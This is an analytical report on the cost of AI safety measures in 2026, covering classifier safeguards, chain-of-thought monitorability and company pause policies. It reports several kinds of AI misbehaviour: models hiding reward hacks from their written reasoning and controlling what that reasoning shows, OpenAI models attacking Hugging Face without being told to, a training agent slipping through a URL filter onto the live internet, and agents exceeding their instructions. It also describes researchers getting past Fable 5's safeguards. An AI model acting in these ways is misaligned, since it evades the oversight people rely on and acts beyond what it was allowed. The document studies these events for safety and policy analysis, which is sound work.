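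Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked only as a precaution. It tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that GPT-5.5 was under no such controls.

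Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are correct, a wide safety margin has a drawback that is easy to overlook. Blocking many harmless tasks gives outsiders many blocks to get around, and each success looks like a failure of the developer's safeguards. A developer whose model allows those tasks avoids this criticism.

It is unclear how much the Amazon report influenced the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said no other departments had formally reviewed it and the rules did not require them to. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using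 Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had provoked it by advertising how dangerous its model was. If they were right, being frank about risks may hurt a developer.

The government eased the controls in two steps. On June 26 it allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

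In between, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, so it is unclear how much the new classifier added. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* makes the fair criticism that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet.

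The government also wanted promises from Anthropic. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

The suspension lasted 18 days. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a newer version 84 days after its release, so the model was unavailable to customers for more than a fifth of its time as the company's leading product. Some extra false positives in debugging were a small loss by comparison. Once the controls were in force, the regulatory loss that a new classifier could avoid (R in the adoption condition) included most of the profit from Fable 5, so almost any classifier that would get the controls lifted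 was worth adopting.

### Fewer false positives and a stronger model

Anthropic first loosened the blocks that provided the least protection. On August 7 it introduced a new classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Its staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and had asked outside experts to comment. They then used the rules to produce new training examples and retrained the classifier. Users could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms or biology homework with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

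Professional researchers gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used to develop a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company planned to serve these customers through programs that check who they are and then relax the safeguards.

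This sort of vetting is another way to keep safeguards from making a model less useful. Classifiers can't reliably infer a person's intentions from a request, so developers set them to block some harmless requests as well. If the developer already knows that a request comes from a hospital laboratory, it can allow more without taking the same risk with everybody else. But the checking takes work, and legitimate users who cannot pass it or don't want to try will still have harmless requests blocked.

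Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic widened the safety margin on its cybersecurity safeguards because the new model was better at cyberattacks. It also improved the classifiers, which produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch but still fired more readily than Opus 5's. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes safety problems that need solving once from those that keep coming back, and this one seems to fit the second kind. Better classifiers can protect a given model while blocking fewer harmless requests, but a more capable model then needs more protection.

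Fable 5.1 also lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, less than three months after the government forced Fable 5 off the market. Most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do was similar to this.

### What classifiers cost in 2025 and 2026

Fable 5's classifiers extend earlier ones, whose drawbacks Anthropic had published. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content, then had a language model generate example conversations from the rules and trained classifiers on them. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on the prototype, no invited tester found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website, which made it useless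 as a product.

An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the same model without classifiers and used 23.7% more computing. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point increase amounted to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's blog post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The increase in computing was more certain, and it is a large expense for a company that pays for computing every time somebody uses its model.

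*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later version of the method that needs less computation and is harder to defeat. The older system judged requests and answers separately, so an attacker could disguise an answer in a code that made sense only alongside the request. The researchers first replaced it with a single classifier that reads the two together, which caught more attacks but needed 50% more computation. They then added a small classifier to screen everything and pass only the suspicious tenth or so to the large one. In the final system, a "probe" does the screening. It is a simple calculation on internal activity that the main model produces anyway, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

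| System | Computing (older system = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Testers found only 13 serious breaches in the older system and one in the last, so the breach rates are much less certain than the saving in computing. If the older system added 23.7% to computing, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, close to the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

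Refusals fell less than Anthropic's publicity suggests. The company compared the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38% and reported a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the older system, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so the drop from that version was about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

By early 2026, a classifier against the worst weapons imposed almost no burden, as the low-cost claim would require. Fable 5 reversed this within months. The two refusal figures are not directly comparable, because one counts requests and the other counts sessions. But if a session contains 20 requests and each has an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, about 1% of sessions will include a refusal. For Fable 5, the figure was up to 5%, and it was far higher for biologists. The increase came from Anthropic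 using the classifiers to cover most of biology and chemistry and a good deal of cybersecurity, instead of a short list of weapons, and not from the classifiers becoming worse. Less burdensome safeguards can lead a developer to protect against more things rather than reduce the total burden.

### Whether customers left

There are no public figures on how many customers left because of the safeguards or during the suspension, but Anthropic said many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, counted the biology fallbacks and the 30-day data retention against the model but still thought it was very obviously the best.

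That judgment probably explains much of why Anthropic could keep the safeguards and still compete. Its head of product management put Fable 5 10 to 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 and other frontier models. A customer who left because of an occasional fallback would have had a weaker model all the time instead of some of the time, so a programmer who rarely set off the classifiers had little reason to leave. Biologists had more reason, since they mostly got Opus 4.8, and any rival's model at that level would have served them as well.

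Anthropic also expected more demand than it could serve. It planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge separately for it until it had enough capacity. A company short of computing capacity loses little when some customers leave, because others are waiting to use the capacity they free up. So L, the profit lost to the safeguard, can be small even if the safeguard annoys many people. That would change if Anthropic had enough capacity to meet demand or if a rival matched the model.

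While Fable 5 was suspended, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest score of any available model on some benchmarks. Fable 5 was again the top scorer on those benchmarks when it returned. This shows that a close substitute was available, but not that anyone switched to it. Anthropic's customers could also have kept using Opus 4.8.

### Does the case count against the low-cost claim?

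The case counts against the simplest version of the claim. Fable 5's safeguards noticeably reduced its performance, yet Anthropic kept nearly all the biology blocks for two months and continued to block professional biology after that. A developer that could not stay competitive with such a safeguard in place would have dropped it or sold the model without it.

But Anthropic led its competitors in model quality, and it gave up part of that lead for safety by letting a weaker model answer some questions. Greenblatt measured such a lead in months of progress instead. A company with an average model and the same classifiers would have had a much smaller lead to give up. Leike's warning about a 10% tax concerned customers who can easily find an equally good model, and in June 2026 most of Fable 5's customers could not.

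Anthropic's steady effort to reduce false positives is weaker evidence than it may seem for the claim that safety measures must cost almost nothing to survive competition. Any company would rather annoy fewer customers, even one with no competitors. The claim predicts that a developer will abandon a safeguard if it cannot make the cost very low. Anthropic reduced false positives mainly on everyday health questions, where it could do so without giving up much safety, but it kept the blocks on virology and toxicology, which drive away a smaller but valuable group of customers.

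The government's role is harder to interpret. It made selling the model conditional on safeguards that its own researchers had tested. Permission to sell is the sort of outside reward that can keep an expensive measure in use, but here it was unreliable. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. The government imposed the controls anyway, three days after the launch. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards needs to know what will satisfy the regulator, and Anthropic had no published standard to go by.

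The threat affected at least one rival. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and delayed the public launch. In July Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release. American frontier developers therefore became less free to leave out such safeguards. The order did not affect Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download and run.

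Models like Kimi can also weaken the case for a safeguard even if they take no customers from the developer. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what other tools, including weaker AI models, already offer. This is sensible, since blocking a task prevents little harm if a free model will do it. But it also means that a jailbreak considered serious today will be considered minor once freely available models catch up, and the developer will then have less reason to keep blocking the task.

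## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Fable 5's customers noticed its classifiers whenever one blocked a harmless request. Customers barely notice another safety measure, keeping a model's reasoning readable. Many current models write out their working in ordinary language before they answer, and a developer can read it to see what a model is doing and why. Keeping that text readable restricts how the developer trains and designs its models, and the main drawback is that this takes extra computing.

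### Why written reasoning lets people check a model

Researchers call a model's written reasoning its chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is right. If the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to make the reasoning look good. But training does reward answers for looking helpful and harmless, so the reasoning can contain things the answer leaves out, such as a plan to cheat.

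In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued for using a model's written reasoning as a safety check. They argued that a model has to write down its reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. While the model produces each token (a word or part of a word), information moves only up the stack. To feed a result from the top back in at the bottom, the model has to write it out and read it again. A long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the text at some point.

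On easier tasks, a model usually writes down its reasoning even though it doesn't need to. This habit gives less assurance, because later training could remove it.

Models' written reasoning is often blunt. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning to look for cheating, and found that this can work far better than examining actions and answers alone. The monitoring model can also be weaker than the model it checks, as GPT-4o was when it monitored o3-mini, so a developer doesn't have to run a second copy of its most expensive model.

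A chain of thought is still an incomplete record. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that harmful reasoning may never appear in the text, and that some dangerous acts need little reasoning. Developers want monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of it. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer, and a model can lose it even while its writing stays clear.

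### Training and designs that erode it

A developer might reward a model for keeping its written reasoning short, because that is cheaper, or inoffensive, because that is easier to show to customers. But rewarding how the reasoning looks can make it less informative, since the model may learn to write what earns the reward and leave out the rest.

According to Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the company measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

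Signs of hacking in the solutions also became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it tried to avoid this pressure by hiding the raw reasoning from users. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the main purpose was to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it, and that making the model harder to copy was secondary. OpenAI has since tried to keep to a rule of not supervising the reasoning, but the rule is becoming harder to apply because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people,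 tools and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those messages.

A change in a model's design can harm readability more than training can. In a looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, data passes several times through the same block of layers before the model writes anything. Each pass can carry the reasoning a step further, but its output is a set of numbers that people can't read. With enough passes, a model could reason at length without writing any of it down, and the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning would no longer hold.

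### What readable reasoning costs

Leaving a model's reasoning alone during training costs little money, but it rules out some techniques that might improve the model. Korbak and colleagues noted that some of these techniques might make models safer, so they did not recommend preserving readability regardless of the drawbacks.

Reading the reasoning costs more than keeping it readable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran a monitor on all external use in which the model operated tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing cost as significant.

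A developer can also get more readable reasoning by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared larger models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason at length. Another model read the reasoning and judged, for example, whether a hint in the question had changed the answer. The score was the share of real cases this reader caught multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly cleared, so a reader that flagged everything would score zero. Longer reasoning generally scored higher. A smaller model reasoning at length could match the ability of a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing overall.

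An example with invented numbers shows where the extra computing comes from. The computing needed for an answer is roughly the model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it writes, so one unit here is a billion parameters multiplied by a thousand tokens. Suppose the two models below are equally capable, and a monitor with 10 billion parameters reads everything they write.

| | Larger model, brief reasoning | Smaller model, long reasoning |
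|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 50 billion |
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Computing for the answer | 200 | 400 |
| Computing for the monitor | 10 | 80 |
| Total | 210 | 480 |

The more readable option uses 129% more computing, well over ten times the tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive. The customer also waits twice as long, even if the smaller model writes each token four times as fast. A developer can use this option only for tasks that a smaller model can do, which may exclude its best model's newest abilities.

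Refusing a looped design could impose an even larger tax. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article about Astra's design, cites studies in which looped Transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing. If those savings held for a frontier model, a developer that refused the design would need two to ten times as much computing as a rival that used it, a tax of 100 to 900%. Businesses were already complaining about the price of the best models, so the developer would probably lose some customers.

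An extra stage of training may be a cheaper way to preserve readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes one that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It uses no monitor, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor looks for. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less readable, and it improved all three. They also aimed to avoid substantially reducing the model's other abilities. If the method works as well on frontier models, the tax might be little more than the cost of the extra training. But models are now mainly losing the need to write things down, and this kind of training seems better suited to strengthening the habit than to restoring the need.

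### What developers had lost by late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

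The clearest loss is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. The institute gave models mathematics problems to answer without written working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would take. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

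*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports this with a wider range of tasks. It estimates that Astra, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

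Models have also gained more control over what they write in their reasoning. When AISI asked models to leave specified content out, recent ones did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In OpenAI's tests, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure what models can do when asked, and AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra's written reasoning is still informative on tasks that need long reasoning, because the model has to write that reasoning down and OpenAI saw no sign of hidden meanings in it.

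OpenAI looked for the causes in a study published in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability. Models became better at reasoning without writing with better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and with some design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

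This is gloomier than what OpenAI reported in March. OpenAI then found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and that further training after pretraining made them worse at it, and it regarded both results as good news. Eight months later, one of the trends it had found reassuring could go in the opposite direction, so a developer can't assume that a training method that keeps reasoning readable in one generation of models will do so in the next.

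### Promises, and one model that tested them

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, they suggested that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training. Many of the paper's authors worked for frontier developers but signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since discussed monitorability in the system cards they publish with new models, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI. This discloses information but does not commit the companies to act on it.

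OpenAI has promised more. It calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research, and in Astra's system card it says it will not accept further losses of readability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. But the card does not specify the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it or whether a later model has crossed it.

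No frontier developer is known to have sold a model that reasons entirely in numbers. OpenAI's Astra is a partial step toward one, because some of its layers use recurrent depth. When The Information, a technology news site, reported this shortly before Astra's release, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He said the longest chain of calculations Astra can do before writing a token is within a factor of two of the longest that GPT-4, a 2023 model, can do.

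Some of the critics worried more about what rivals would do next than about Astra. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical limits. A standard would matter most to developers that want to keep their models' reasoning readable but would lose too much ground to competitors if they did so alone.

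Developers can also break the rule by mistake. Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally let training act on the reasoning of some Claude models, which may be why those models had more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models before Astra. A test of the finished model is therefore better evidence than a developer's promise about its training methods.

### Who rewards it

The European Union gives developers a reason to measure readability. Constantin (2026) explained in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers submit the reports Korbak and colleagues asked for to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. The code is voluntary, and reporting makes a decline in readability harder to hide but not illegal, so the effect on R, the regulatory loss a developer avoids, is probably small. Britain has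 not gone as far. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI said it was not seeking to mandate requirements and wanted to develop best practice with the industry.

It is unclear whether any buyer or insurer pays for readable reasoning. Buyers would find readability hard to judge because they would need to see the raw text, which OpenAI hides from them. Hiding the text helps to keep it honest but makes its readability harder to check. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend either hiding or showing it for much the same reason. An outside tester with special access, such as AISI, can get around this problem, and a buyer could rely on its results.

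The developer itself benefits more directly. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways that OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. A developer that can't explain such an incident may have to keep a model off the market for longer. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck on AI progress generally. If he is right, readability is valuable even to a company that cares only about speed, provided the company would hold back a model it could not monitor.

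### Competition or general progress

If the low-cost claim is right, developers will give up readable reasoning because keeping it puts them at too great a disadvantage against rivals that do without it. Most of the loss so far seems to be a side effect of better pretraining instead. A model that predicts text better can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for this link across models. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Any developer would want better pretraining, even one with no competitors, and no developer had to reject a known safety measure for readability to decline.

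This explanation comes largely from OpenAI, which has an interest in it. Pachocki said the downward trend did not depend on changes such as recurrent depth, but outsiders cannot examine Astra's design to check. Astra also did far better without written reasoning than forecasters had expected from the trend. Better pretraining may explain the whole jump, but so might a combination of pretraining, the looped layers and test problems in the training data. As draganover points out, design changes can add to the effect of better pretraining.

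General progress is not entirely separate from competition. Once a large model can do a task with little written reasoning, a developer could still offer a smaller model that writes out more of it, and pay for the extra computing. If developers decline to do this because customers would object to the price, they are refusing a known cost, as we would expect if the low-cost claim is true. Without rivals, they might also scale up their models more slowly, which would give monitoring time to catch up.

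Recurrent depth is a better test of the claim, because the developer knows in advance what it saves and what it gives up. OpenAI took some of the saving and says it left the rest. If so, it has been accepting a safety tax that few customers can see and no law requires. The size of the tax depends on how well deeper loops would work in a frontier model, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If they would have gained little or made the model too hard to train, OpenAI gave up almost nothing. If they would have halved the cost of each answer, a rival that used them could charge much less than OpenAI, which would then have to justify keeping its limit despite the rival's lower prices.

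## Company safety pledges when rivals do not follow

OpenAI gave up some efficiency when it limited recurrent depth. A company that keeps a promise to pause training until it can make a model safe loses time instead, because its rivals keep improving their models in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies on when they would hold a model back, and both policies cover what happens if a rival is less careful.

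### What the two policies allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the "High" level if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises to safeguard such a model during development too, and to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

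OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. Such a release would raise the risk to everyone, so OpenAI's own precautions would prevent less harm. But OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It can then change only the safeguards for the capability concerned. It must announce the change and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to prove that it is.

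That last condition limits how far competition can lower standards. Two developers that both follow the rule cannot keep undercutting each other, because each must keep its standards above the other's. Either could still lower its standards to just above those of a third company that follows no such rule. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

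Anthropic started with a stronger promise. Its first policy, from September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", which were sets of safeguards that models would need once they became capable enough. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's safety procedures. A revision in October 2024 kept the commitment.

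Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from February 24, dropped it. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons or improve them, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and pursue safety goals that it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. An appendix explains when it would still delay a model:

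| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors at the frontier have contained catastrophic risk | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
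| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind or ahead, the situation that most worries people who think competition undermines safety.

OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic promises to delay only if it can establish that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Developers know little about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Without that information, OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards, but Anthropic would not have to delay.

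### Why Anthropic gave up its promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if only one developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told *Time*, in remarks that Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

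Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. The thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they posed little risk, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped.

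Anthropic had left the highest safety levels in its policy largely undefined, and they might have required safeguards that no company could build alone. One example was protection from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined these levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

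Anthropic kept the safeguards it already needed, which it said it had introduced at "reasonable costs". It dropped an open-ended promise that could have stopped it from developing stronger models for years. No rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and competing, so expecting competition was enough to make it drop the promise. This supports the claim that safety measures must cost almost nothing to survive competition, although a promise that might be impossible to fulfil would be hard to keep even without rivals.

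Other companies had followed the easier part of Anthropic's example, which was to write down what they would do about a dangerous model. A developer gives up much less by doing this than by holding a model back. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to publish such documents.

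In Gan's model, one lab's deep restraint still reduced the probability of catastrophe, which gives some reason to doubt that a careful company would make the world less safe by pausing alone. If a lab slows only slightly, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. With three labs, they slow down if the commercial prize is worth more than three times what each lab has at stake apart from the prize, and speed up if it is worth less.

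But every lab in that model devotes the same share of its computing to safety, so the model leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that careless companies would replace a careful one. Anthropic's argument works only if the company is more careful than those that would move ahead of it, which many of its critics doubt.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that outsiders widely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make such a promise if Anthropic could not. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February revision. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*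 (2026), the signatories included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They probably agree on little besides their distrust of the company. By November 24 the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

In Anthropic's defence, it had always described the policy as something it would revise, and it announced the change before reaching the levels in question. But rivals have little reason to show restraint in return for a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three further versions.

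### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, gives two reasons: the company's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra, then in development, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining tasks one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced these measures, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It was moving tasks involving Astra to more secure systems,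 starting with safety and alignment work, and many were still waiting to move.

The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Simple detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the run if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30, according to Fortune (2026).

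Anthropic did not follow. Days earlier, it had cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards were good enough to continue without a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes the news site Axios as saying that OpenAI had "blink[ed] first". It also notes the reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious of the two.

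A second incident led to a wider pause. On September 20 an AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up, got onto the live internet and used a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. OpenAI had assumed that its models could not reach the live internet and that its monitoring would catch any that did. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause lasted until October 1.

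OpenAI also delayed a product on September 28, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, added that OpenAI had recently disclosed other cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites.

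The same day, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In October it described using its strongest models to attack the new training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* covers escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. By November OpenAI was training its frontier models offline and could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

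### Whether the pauses set OpenAI back

OpenAI said the August measures had been very costly and had delayed its frontier research. It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, though the figure varied widely between tasks.

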